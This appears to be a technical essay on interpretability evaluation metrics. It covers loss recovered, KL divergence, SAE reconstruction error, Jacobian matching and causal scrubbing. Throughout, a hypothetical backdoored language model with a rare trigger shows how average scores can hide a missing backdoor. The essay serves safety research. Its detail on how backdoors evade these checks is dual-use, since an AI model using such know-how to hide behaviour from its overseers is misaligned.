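A perfect copy, backdoor included, scores 100%. A researcher who could measure the scores this precisely and chose the replacement with the higher score would choose the wrong one. If the payload followed the trigger half the time and ordinary text followed it the other half, with a 15-nat difference in loss each way, the two effects would cancel and both replacements would score exactly 100%.

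At a trigger rate of one in a million, these differences are too small to matter, but their sign becomes important when researchers compensate for rarity by adding triggers to the test text. Suppose they insert the trigger into ordinary documents until the original predicts the payload at 1% of positions, but leave the rest of the text unchanged. The original's mean loss rises to 2.15 nats, the replacement's stays at 2.00, and the score is 10.00 / 9.85, or 101.5%. If they also insert the payload, the replacement's loss rises instead, and it scores about 98.5%. The two tests involve the same omission and the same number of affected positions, and differ only in the text after the trigger.

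Loss recovered can exceed 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got such a score for SAEs on an attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B, where replacing the output with its mean *reduced* the loss. They attributed this to having trained the SAEs on a different dataset from the one Google used to train Gemma. Part of what Gemma computed there was unhelpful on the new text, so a substitute could improve the loss by dropping it. A backdoor is an extreme case of computation that is unhelpful on clean text.

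This case also shows that mean ablation can fail as a baseline. If the ablated loss is lower than the original loss, the denominator is negative, so a replacement with a higher loss gets a higher score.

### Comparing with the original instead of the text

KL divergence avoids the sign problem because it compares the replacement's output distribution Q with the original's distribution P and ignores which token comes next in the text. The two measures are closely related. If the next token t really were a random draw from P, the expected rise in loss would be

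E[−ln Q(t) + ln P(t)] = Σ P(t) ln( P(t) / Q(t) ) = KL(P‖Q).

The rise in loss is therefore a good guide to the KL divergence when the original's predictions fit the text well. The fit is worst when the original assigns high probability to a payload that isn't in the text. The replacement's loss can then be 15 nats lower than the original's while the KL divergence is still 15 nats, as in the running example. If researchers insert triggers into ordinary text, the missing backdoor will raise the KL divergence whether or not they also insert the payload.

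One argument for still preferring loss is that two models can disagree about unlikely tokens in ways that don't matter, and a researcher may not want an explanation to account for all of that noise. But if the original model predicts the actual text better than the replacement does, the replacement has probably lost something real. This reasoning works for everyday text, but when a backdoor is triggered, the original model is confidently wrong about the text, and that error is what a safety researcher needs to know about.

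The weighting is the same as before, so the mean KL divergence of the copy without the backdoor is still only 0.000015 nats. The ordinary SAE's is around 0.10 nats, if its rise in loss is a reasonable estimate. Swapping P and Q would change the KL divergence at each affected position, but not the number of affected positions.

A good KL divergence score can also be easy to get on everyday text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only modestly worse on both loss and KL divergence. A version whose random decoder could change slightly came close to the fully trained SAEs and sometimes beat them.

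Some researchers use KL divergence to train SAEs as well as test them. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) replaces the usual reconstruction term with the KL divergence between the outputs of the spliced network and the original. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) uses less compute by training an SAE in the usual way and then briefly fine-tuning it with KL divergence. This reduced the loss substantially, but two other kinds of fine-tuning gave similar gains, and combining the methods gave less than the sum of their gains. Karvonen suspects that they all correct the same easily fixed error. An error that accounts for so much of the mean loss is probably spread across everyday text, so this kind of fine-tuning, like ordinary SAE training, would barely penalize the SAE for leaving out a backdoor.

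## Reconstruction error

Loss and KL divergence both judge a replacement by the network's outputs. Reconstruction error compares the activations themselves, so researchers can compute it without running the rest of the network. For an SAE, the mean squared error is the average squared distance between an activation vector x and its reconstruction x̂:

MSE = E‖x − x̂‖².

For a transcoder, x is the output of the MLP and x̂ is the transcoder's prediction of it. Activations are much larger in some networks and layers than in others, so researchers usually divide by the variance:

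normalized reconstruction error = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always outputs x̄ scores 1. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call this the fraction of variance unexplained. Other papers, such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026), subtract it from 1 and report explained variance, so an error of 0.10 is the same result as 90% of variance explained.

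### A missing direction

Suppose the network marks the trigger by adding a vector of length a, in some direction u, to its activations wherever the payload is active. An SAE has no feature for u but reconstructs everything else perfectly. Its squared error is then a² at a fraction p of positions and zero at the rest, so

MSE = p · a².

This is the general bound pB, with B = a². If a² is a quarter of the activation variance, which would make u a prominent direction, missing the backdoor adds 0.000001 × 0.25 = 0.00000025 to the normalized error in the running example. If the ordinary SAE has a normalized error of 0.10 (which equals its rise in loss in nats only by coincidence), its error is 400,000 times as large as the backdoor's contribution.

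With next-token loss, the ratio was only about 6,700. At an affected position, missing the backdoor raises the loss by 15 nats, 150 times the ordinary SAE's average rise. But the squared error from missing the backdoor there is only 2.5 times the ordinary SAE's average squared error, so even someone who checked the reconstruction position by position might not notice anything odd at that position.

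The contribution could easily be smaller. Other features in the dictionary may reconstruct part of u, so that only the rest adds to the error. The network may also mark the trigger at a single token, with attention carrying the information to later positions. For a 500-token payload, the direction would then be active on one token instead of 500, and the contribution would fall to 0.0000000005.

If the SAE also makes an ordinary error e at an affected position, the squared error there is

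‖e‖² + 2a(e · u) + a².

The middle term can raise or lower the total at any one position, but it averages to zero unless the ordinary errors tend to point along u or against it.

### Rare but enormous activations

Reconstruction error weights a direction by its frequency times its squared size, a², so a rare direction can matter if it is large enough. At a trigger rate of one in a million, a direction would add 0.10 to the normalized error only if a² were 100,000 times the variance. The vector would then be about 316 times as long as the typical distance between an activation and the mean.

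Transformers produce rare activations of enormous size, known as massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction, which they attribute to massive activations. They also tested Qwen Scope, a published set of SAEs for the Qwen models. When they discarded activations with extreme norms, about 0.8% of the total, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from around 99% to about 3%. Those few activations had accounted for nearly all of the variance, so the score had depended almost entirely on how well the SAEs reconstructed them.

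I doubt that a trigger feature would be among the massive activations, which depend little on what the text is about. In Llama-3.1-8B, they occur mainly at the first position. They serve as attention sinks, which attention heads attend to when nothing in the text is relevant, so a network needs them in practically every document. A marker for a trigger only has to be large enough for later layers to detect. Even one 20 times as long as the typical distance from the mean would add just 400 × 0.000001 = 0.0004 to the normalized error.

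Massive activations make a missing backdoor harder to detect because they inflate the variance in the denominator. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The overall score understated the error in the remaining directions by a factor of about 890. If u is one of those directions and a² is a quarter of their variance, the missing backdoor adds only about 0.0000000003 to the unexplained fraction of total variance.

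Preprocessing can remove any advantage a large norm might give. Qwen Scope excluded activations with extreme norms from the training data, which would also exclude any such activations that a trigger produced. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale every activation to a standard size, which limits how large a² can be.

### Competition for dictionary space

SAE training minimizes the same average, plus a penalty for activity. Training can therefore cause the omission that the score then fails to show.

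Consider what a feature for u would save. Without it, each affected position costs a² in squared error. With it, the SAE can set the feature's activation to h and pay (a − h)² + λh, where λ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. The best choice is h = a − λ/2, provided that a is larger than λ/2, and the average saving over all positions is

p · (a − λ/2)².

This is positive however small p is. An ideal SAE with unlimited room in its dictionary would include a feature for the trigger, since the feature adds no penalty while it is inactive. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues find theoretically that standard SAEs recover the true features when these are extremely sparse and generally fail otherwise, so rarity alone doesn't explain an omission.

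But real dictionaries can hold only a limited number of features. If features don't overlap, the best dictionary of a given size contains the ones that reduce the error most. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the trigger feature in the running example reduces the error by 0.00000025 of the variance. A faint feature that is active at one position in a thousand, with a squared size of a thousandth of the variance, reduces it by four times as much and would take the trigger feature's place.

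Some SAEs favor large activations when choosing which features are active. BatchTopK, for example, keeps only the largest activations in each batch. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) calls the result an "activation lottery", in which rare features with large activations tend to be selected. Its synthetic test includes rare features that are active 2% of the time with a standard deviation of 1.0, and common ones that are active 20% of the time with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean squared contribution is 0.02 for a rare feature and 0.008 for a common one. But 2% is not very rare, and a feature active one time in a million would need a standard deviation of about 89 to contribute as much as the common one.

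The best direct evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to miss rare features comes from a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where the true features are known. The activations were sums of features drawn from a set of 3,200, whose frequencies ranged from about 6% down to about three in a million. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

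Each SAE had 3,200 features, enough for one per true feature, so lack of room can't fully explain the missed features. An SAE also has to learn each feature from examples, and examples of the rarest ones hardly ever appeared in training. But rarity can't fully explain the misses either, because when all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types still recovered almost none. An explained variance of 71% is also mediocre, so the test doesn't show how many rare features an SAE with a near-perfect score would miss.

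Bigger dictionaries help, but slowly. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports an estimate that an SAE may need a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If the payload in the running example is 500 tokens long, the trigger itself occurs once in 500 million tokens, so by the same rule it would need 500 million features. The SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million.

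### SAEs specialized for rare concepts

Muhamed and colleagues tried to capture rare concepts without such enormous dictionaries. They start with a small set of text about the subject, search a large corpus for similar text, and fine-tune an existing SAE on what they find. This raises p, because a concept that is rare on the web as a whole may be common in the retrieved text, where a feature for it reduces reconstruction error much more.

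For physics, the researchers expanded a seed of 9,200 tokens into 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. The language model predicted physics papers better with the specialized SAE spliced in than with an SAE fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText, at the same number of active features. The specialized SAE also had features for more of the rare words in those papers.

They then tried specialized SAEs on a fairness problem. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. They looked for SAE features that carried gender information and removed them. Accuracy on the worst-served group (female professors, for instance) rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with ordinary SAEs and to 88.5% with specialized ones. However, retraining the classifier after the removal almost closed the gap, bringing accuracy to 89.0% with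 ordinary SAEs and 89.5% with specialized ones.

Their other change was to the training objective. Tilted risk minimization replaces the average loss over N examples with

(1/t) ln( (1/N) Σ exp(t · L_i) ),

where L_i is the loss on example i and t is the tilt. As t approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest single loss.

Suppose the SAE's loss is 0.10 at every ordinary position and 0.35 at the one position in a million where the payload is active. The ordinary average is 0.10000025. The tilted loss is about 0.100001 with t = 10, but 0.21 with t = 100. The exponential offsets the position's rarity once t times the extra loss exceeds ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8.

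In a small test on a language model trained on children's stories, Muhamed and colleagues trained SAEs of 64 features with a tilt of a billion. The tilted SAE had a lower maximum error and lower errors on rare tokens than an SAE trained the usual way, but a slightly higher average error. A researcher who chose by average error would therefore pick the SAE that does worse on rare tokens.

Neither method reliably captures an unknown backdoor. Specialized SAEs need seed text, which researchers don't have if they don't know what the trigger looks like. Tilted training needs no seed, but it can only emphasize examples in the data, and it computes the tilted loss one batch at a time. At the running example's trigger rate, only about one in 250 batches of 4,096 tokens (the size used for the physics SAEs) would contain a position with the payload active, if positions were independent. Ordinary errors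 also vary far more than my calculation assumes, and the tilt emphasizes any position with a large error, including typos and odd formatting. Muhamed and colleagues add that high tilts can make training slower and numerically unstable.

### Equal errors with unequal effects

Even at a single position, a small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the output, because later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others, and squared error weights all directions equally.

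Suppose that later layers raise the payload token's logit by g · a when the activation contains a vector of length a along u. Halving a and doubling g leaves the network's behavior unchanged but cuts the missing direction's contribution to the squared error to a quarter. The assumption that a² is a quarter of the variance was therefore generous, because a network could implement the same backdoor with a much weaker signal, as long as the signal stands out from the noise.

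A well-known test from early 2024 suggested that SAE errors tend to fall in sensitive directions. It compared SAE reconstructions in the residual stream of GPT-2 small with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. One explanation for this puzzling difference was that SAEs systematically lose something the model needs.

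Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but found a more ordinary explanation for much of it. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction consists mostly of directions the model hardly uses. For a fairer comparison, they generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and moved the original activation along the difference between the two. These changes affected the output about as much as SAE errors of the same size, although the match varied by layer. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes toward activations it produces than to changes in random directions.

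SAE errors therefore look much less strange than they first did. But the follow-up, if anything, strengthens the case against relying on reconstruction error, because errors of the same size can differ severalfold in their effects for mundane reasons. The original test didn't find a larger gap for rarer tokens, so it isn't evidence about rare inputs in particular.

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error has a clean power-law relationship with KL divergence when only the size of the SAE changes and the number of active features stays fixed. Among such SAEs, lower error reliably means a closer match in the outputs. But both measures are averages, and they hardly change when an SAE fails to capture a rarely triggered backdoor.

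### A good fit by a different mechanism

A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's outputs in a different way from the MLP itself. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example, which he presents as preliminary. The network to be explained computes the absolute value of each input number, using two ReLU units per number:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

Most inputs are zero at any given time, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network with a sparsity penalty learns nearly the same units.

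Olah then repeats one input vector, r = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the training data. The original network handles it like any other input, with three active units. But the transcoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by learning a single feature that detects r and outputs r, which is correct because r has no negative entries. It did so when r made up only 5% of the data. Olah found that such features depend on the product of repetition and sparsity pressure, so both are necessary.

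The transcoder's output is correct at r but can differ from the original network's at nearby inputs. Suppose the new feature computes ReLU(r · x − 2) and multiplies the result by r. At r, this gives (1, 1, 1, 0, …). If the first input falls to 0.8, the original network outputs (0.8, 1, 1, 0, …), but the feature outputs (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0, …) because the transcoder treats three independent numbers as one pattern. If inputs near r but not equal to it are rare in the data, these mistakes will barely raise the average error.

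In the toy model, the transcoder adds a special case that the original lacks. A replacement that misses the original's backdoor omits a special case instead. Both can have a low average error, because the data contain few of the inputs on which the replacement and the original disagree. Olah notes that their mechanisms can differ only so much, because each transcoder has to match the network after a single layer, which leaves less freedom than matching only the final output.

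*Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers some support for transcoders, from a test in which the true features are known. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (1 would mean identical directions), compared with 0.465 for an SAE. But the transcoder's features matched the true ones only partly even though its reconstruction was almost perfect, with a normalized error of only 0.01.

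### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the two mechanisms respond to small changes. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. At r, the original network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal for the first three inputs and zeros elsewhere in that block, since each output depends only on its own input. With the feature that recognizes r, the transcoder has ones throughout the block. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference:

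‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. In this example, the penalty at r is 6 even though the reconstruction error there is zero. Computing whole Jacobians is expensive for a real network, so Olah multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

In the toy model, this removed the feature that recognized r, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah also describes how a transcoder can get around the penalty by adding features that are barely active but have large weights, which change the Jacobian with little effect on sparsity. A perfect match may not be desirable anyway, because if a network spreads its features over many shared neurons, its Jacobian contains side effects that a good explanation should leave out.

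Comparing Jacobians exposes problems in real transcoders that reconstruction error misses. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B and its transcoder. Features that closely tracked single neurons accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features reached about 0.05 on their own. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the Jacobian match got worse as they made transcoders larger. Their alternative, which replaces an MLP with a set of linear transformations, each active only some of the time, matched the Jacobian better at the same sparsity.

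This comparison is also an average over data. Lindsey and colleagues compare the Jacobians at each data point and then take the mean, and a training penalty works the same way. The Jacobian on ordinary text can miss a backdoor waiting to be triggered, because it describes how the network would respond to only very small changes. If the backdoor depends on a ReLU unit that is off for ordinary text, a small change leaves the unit off, so the unit contributes exactly zero to the Jacobian. The original and a replacement without the backdoor then have identical Jacobians wherever the unit is off. If the unit is on only where the payload is active, the omission can lower the average cosine similarity by at most 2p, or 0.000002 in the running example, because cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

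## Causal scrubbing

Loss recovered and reconstruction error are measures of a trained substitute, such as an SAE or a transcoder. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of the network without training a substitute. Researchers state what information each activation carries, then replace activations with ones the same network computed on other inputs. If the explanation is right, swapping activations that carry the same information should leave the network's performance unchanged.

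Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the method. Barez and colleagues still describe it as one of two popular ways to test whether a circuit (a small set of components) produces the behavior researchers attribute to it.

### How the procedure works

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computations, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a mapping from the nodes of the simpler graph to activations in the network. In one of Redwood's examples, each input is three numbers with a true-or-false label. According to the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of those two is, while C is irrelevant.

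The algorithm works backward from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset, such as (5, 6, 7), with the label "true".
2. D should represent "true" for this input, so draw another input for which it should also represent "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, draw one that agrees on the second number, such as (2, 3, 6).
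4. For C, draw any input at all.
5. Compute D from these activations, finish the run, and measure the loss against the reference input's label.

The researchers repeat this for many reference inputs and average the losses. In a deeper network, the same steps continue from A and B back to the input. They draw each input uniformly from those the hypothesis allows, so a detailed hypothesis can mix activations from many sources. One of Redwood's hypotheses combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, the procedure intervenes on every connection in the network, including those the hypothesis treats as important.

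Earlier tests often set an irrelevant activation to zero or to its mean. Redwood's team preferred to resample it from a random input, because people who call an activation irrelevant usually mean that it carries no useful information about the current input, not that the network would work equally well with that part deleted. A resampled activation has a normal size and normal variation, but no connection to the current input.

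### The scrubbing score

The scrubbing score compares three mean losses:

scrubbing score = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original).

To get L_shuffled, researchers shuffle the labels and compare each of the original network's outputs with the label of a random input. A score of 100% means scrubbing left the mean loss unchanged, and 0% means the scrubbed network does no better than if its outputs were unrelated to the inputs. Like loss recovered, the score can be negative or exceed 100%.

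Redwood's team first tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and close parentheses, and that a third head checks the nesting depth. The score was 88% when they also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they specified this only for the third head, and 72% when they did both. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

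These percentages look better than they are. The original network's loss was 0.0003 nats, and its loss with shuffled labels was 4.30, because a very confident network has a high loss when the labels are wrong. A score of 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22 nats. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of only 0.57 nats and score 87% by the same formula.

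The other experiment was on induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. For example, if "Dursley" appeared earlier and the current token is "Durs", they predict "ley". A simple account of how these heads work in a two-layer model scored 35%. Several refinements, such as letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised the score to 86%.

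The induction scores use a different baseline from the parenthesis scores. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, 0% is the loss when only the induction heads' outputs are taken from another text. That substitution raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 nats, so the whole scale covers 0.053 nats. Most of the simple account's failure came from the claim that the heads' queries depend only on the current token. That claim alone scored 51%, the claims about the heads' other two inputs scored 79% and 90%, and all three together scored 35%.

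In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, co-author Buck Shlegeris said he was confused about what such percentages mean. He suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding adversarial examples. Causal scrubbing can still be a demanding test for everyday behavior. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even circuits from networks trained to be easy to interpret were not fully faithful by this standard, and uses mean ablation instead.

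### Leaving out the trigger detector

Suppose the backdoor in the running example works through a single activation, the trigger detector, which is on wherever the payload is active and off everywhere else. Suppose also that a hypothesis explains the rest of the network perfectly but treats the detector as irrelevant. Scrubbing then replaces the detector's activation with its value on a random input, and the other swaps have no effect. Each token position counts as a separate input, as in the induction experiments.

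A replacement model without the backdoor never produces the payload. The scrubbed network still produces it at a fraction p of positions, but almost always the wrong ones. Every position, with or without the trigger, has a one-in-a-million chance of receiving an activation from another position that has the trigger, and it produces the payload only if it receives one.

How much this changes the loss depends on what the text contains after the trigger. Assume first that the payload follows the trigger wherever it appears in D, and that missing a payload costs B nats, as does producing one in the wrong place. The scrubbed network misses a payload at a fraction p(1 − p) of positions and produces a false one at another (1 − p)p, so the mean loss rises by

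2p(1 − p)B.

For p = 0.000001 and B = 15, this is 0.00003 nats. The false payloads make it twice the effect of removing the backdoor. If the loss with shuffled labels is 12.00 nats, the hypothesis scores 99.9997%.

Now assume that the text always continues normally, as it would in a clean corpus that happens to contain the trigger. Every payload is then a mistake in both the original and scrubbed networks. Let T be 1 where the original's detector is on and 0 elsewhere, and let c be the extra loss that the payload would cause at a given position. The payload adds E[T · c] to the original's average loss. In the scrubbed network, the detector's state is independent of the position, so the payload adds E[T] · E[c]. If c is 15 nats everywhere, both quantities equal 15p, and the score is exactly 100%.

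This result doesn't depend on the trigger being rare. If half of all positions contained the trigger, the scrubbed network would behave differently from the original at half of all positions, and the score would still be 100%. In practice, c would vary a little. With the rare trigger, if the payload added 16 nats of loss at triggered positions and 15 elsewhere, scrubbing would lower the mean loss by about 0.000001 nats.

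Real text may fall between these two extremes. If the payload follows a fraction q of the triggers and each mistake adds a loss of B, average loss rises by 2p(1 − p)qB. When the text continues normally, leaving out the backdoor looks like an improvement under loss recovered but makes no difference to the scrubbing score, because scrubbing moves the payload instead of removing it.

### When errors cancel

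The case with ordinary text shows cancellation, in which swaps make the network worse on some inputs and better on others. Cancellation can only happen if the network already makes mistakes, since otherwise no swap could lower the loss. A backdoor causes such mistakes whenever the text doesn't contain the payload.

Researchers who tested causal scrubbing on small artificial networks built a simpler example, in which a network has to add up four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The network computes the sum and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis being tested is that the last number doesn't matter, which is false. After scrubbing, the error is 2 in half of the cases, 4 in a quarter and 0 in the remaining quarter. The mean error is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%, even though scrubbing changed half of the network's answers.

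A false hypothesis can even make a network appear to perform much better than it does. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a guessing game with an easy and a hard mode, which occur equally often. A right answer earns 2 points in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, a wrong answer loses 1 point in easy mode and 20 in hard mode, and "I don't know" scores zero. The network can't predict the answers, so it guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points.

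The false hypothesis is that the network computes the right answer in hard mode. Scrubbing can then replace a hard question with an easy one for which the network's guess happens to be the right answer to the hard question. This happens half the time, so the scrubbed network averages 5 points on hard questions. It does worse on easy ones, but its overall average is about 2.6 points, more than ten times the original's.

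A wrong explanation can score higher than the right one even without cancellation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds that the one that performs worse on held-out inputs sometimes gets the higher faithfulness score, even when researchers resample activations instead of setting them to zero or the mean.

Some hypotheses score 100% on D because they are correct there, but fail on other inputs. Suppose a network checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y, and a hypothesis describes this part as checking whether x is greater than y. The two checks always agree for positive numbers, so no swap among positive inputs can reveal the difference. But for x = −1 and y = 2, the first is true and the second is false. A negative number could therefore act as a trigger that the hypothesis doesn't cover. The researchers who built the addition example conclude that an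 interpretation can be no more reassuring than the most malicious implementation that fits it.

### Limits that the authors stated

Redwood Research was open about several of the method's weaknesses, and rare triggers make most of them worse.

The algorithm can only swap in activations from inputs in the dataset. If a hypothesis concerns a property that only one input has, that input can only be swapped with itself. Even a hypothesis that includes the trigger detector and describes it correctly would therefore go almost untested in the running example, because the trigger would appear about once in a dataset of a million positions. A method that could generate new inputs with the property would solve this.

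Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish features that always occur together in the dataset, and it barely distinguishes features that nearly always do. If D contains no dates after 2024, causal scrubbing can't tell a detector for "the year is 2024" from one for "the year is 2024 or later". If D contains no triggers, it can't tell a trigger detector from an activation that is always off.

Causal scrubbing may also fail to reject an incomplete hypothesis. For example, a network may have a rule of thumb that works on most inputs, plus a circuit that suppresses the rule where it would fail. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing circuit only hurts performance. A researcher who leaves this circuit out of the hypothesis will overestimate how much the rule contributes, which can hide the fact that other important components are missing too.

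Independent sampling can also reduce noise. If two error terms are always equal, each with variance σ², their sum has a variance of 4σ². Taking them from different inputs makes them independent and cuts the variance to 2σ², which can lower the loss for no good reason. This seems to have happened, more or less, with the parenthesis checker. The researchers divided one head's inputs into parts and sampled the parts separately. This made the hypothesis more specific, which should have made it harder to satisfy, but the score rose from 77% to 84%, a gain they considered unjustified. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier version of the work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues therefore call for some form of adversarial checking to avoid endorsing false hypotheses.

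### Why use an average at all?

*Causal scrubbing* argues in its appendix against addressing cancellation by comparing the two networks on each input instead of comparing their mean losses, because some of a network's behavior is noise. If an explanation had to match a network's output on every input, it would need to account for all the output of a network with random weights, even though such a network does nothing interesting.

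The authors also argue that researchers often want to explain average performance itself. For instance, they may want to know why a network does well on a test set in order to predict whether it will do well on new data. In a discussion below the appendix, a reader objected, giving the example of a network that computes sin(x) and is tested on data where the right answer is always zero. A hypothesis that turned its output into cos(x) would have the same mean squared error over a full cycle. One author replied that researchers who want to explain why the network computes sin(x) should choose a performance measure that compares its output with sin(x).

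Average fidelity is a good measure of how well a hypothesis explains a network's predictions on ordinary text, because a backdoor that is active at one position in a million has almost nothing to do with them. But a hypothesis can explain those predictions almost perfectly and still omit the backdoor, which matters to someone who wants to know what the network might do after release. Redwood Research hoped to use such explanations against failures too rare to find by random sampling, but expected this to require improved versions of the causal scrubbing algorithm.

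### Comparing the networks input by input

The simplest repair is to take the absolute difference in loss on each input before averaging:

E|L_scrubbed(x) − L_original(x)|.

Gains can then no longer offset losses. In the running example, the result is 2p(1 − p)B whether or not the text contains the payload. This is still only 0.00003 nats, because the two networks differ at only about two positions in a million.

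The concern about noise is serious here. Suppose that random interference inside the network raises the loss by 0.5 nats at half of all positions and lowers it by 0.5 nats at the rest. Scrubbing under a hypothesis that treats the interference as irrelevant leaves the mean loss unchanged, but it changes the loss by 1 nat at half of all positions. The mean absolute difference is therefore 0.5 nats, over 16,000 times the effect of the missing trigger detector.

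Absolute differences in loss can also miss changes in the output. In the addition example, a network whose answers were 2 too low would have the same error on every input as one whose answers were 2 too high. KL divergence avoids this by comparing the two networks' output distributions directly. But if a missed payload and a false one each produce a divergence of about 15 nats, the mean is again about 0.00003 nats.

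*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that, when a perfect explanation is possible, a perfect score on this measure guarantees agreement only on almost every query under the chosen distribution. "Almost every" is meant in the mathematical sense, so the explanation and the model can disagree in any way on queries with zero probability. If the trigger is a secret string that never occurs in D, a perfect score gives no information about whether the explanation captures the model's response to it.

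### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

An adversary could instead search for the swaps that do the most damage. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proposes a version in which the adversary adds detail to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the adversary's addition allow it. If the addition changes the mean loss a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

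In the guessing game, the adversary can add that the mode matters. Hard questions then swap only with other hard questions, the network again outputs "I don't know", and the average falls from about 2.6 points to the true 0.25. The causal scrubbing paper leaves open how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network's computation in incompatible ways, and it suggests that no efficient method can reject every false explanation.

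But this kind of adversary can't expose the missing trigger detector. The appendix proves that, under any hypothesis, the inputs that supply a given activation still follow the distribution D overall. So the detector is on in a fraction p of runs, whatever detail the adversary adds. The scrubbed and original networks can differ only where the reference input or the input supplying the swapped-in activation has the trigger. This happens at no more than a fraction 2p of positions, so the mean loss can change by at most 2pB. If the text continues normally and every payload has the same loss, the mean loss doesn't change.

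A more aggressive adversary uses the single worst activation the hypothesis allows everywhere. Since the hypothesis treats the detector as irrelevant, the adversary can always take the detector's activation from a triggered input. The network then produces the payload at every position, and the mean loss rises by (1 − p)B, or almost 15 nats. The table gives the effect of the missing detector, in nats, at three trigger rates.

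| Measure | One in a million | 1% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in mean loss, payload in the text | 0.00003 | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| Rise in mean loss, ordinary text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute difference in loss | 0.00003 | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.00003 | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| Rise in mean loss, worst single swap | 15.0 | 14.9 | 7.5 |

Only the worst single swap solves both problems. It gives the same result for either kind of text, and it works best when the trigger is rare. But the adversary needs at least one triggered input to take the activation from, and rare triggers are still hard to find by sampling.

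Averaging can also hide failures that the adversary has found. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how to concentrate tests on suspected failures and then reweight the results so that the final score still estimates the original average. Suppose half of the tests take the detector's activation from a known triggered input. The payload appears in the wrong place almost immediately, but each such test gets a weight of about 0.000002 to correct for how rarely the swap would occur by chance. A researcher will therefore discover the backdoor by looking at the individual failures, but not from the final score alone.

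Judging explanations by their worst swap may also rule out some that are good enough for most purposes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces and predicted which pieces each input needs. An adversary then searched for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose full or partial removal changed the output most. The mean KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 with 20 optimization steps to 40.2 with 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness to such an adversary is desirable, so a bad result doesn't necessarily mean the explanation has missed something important.

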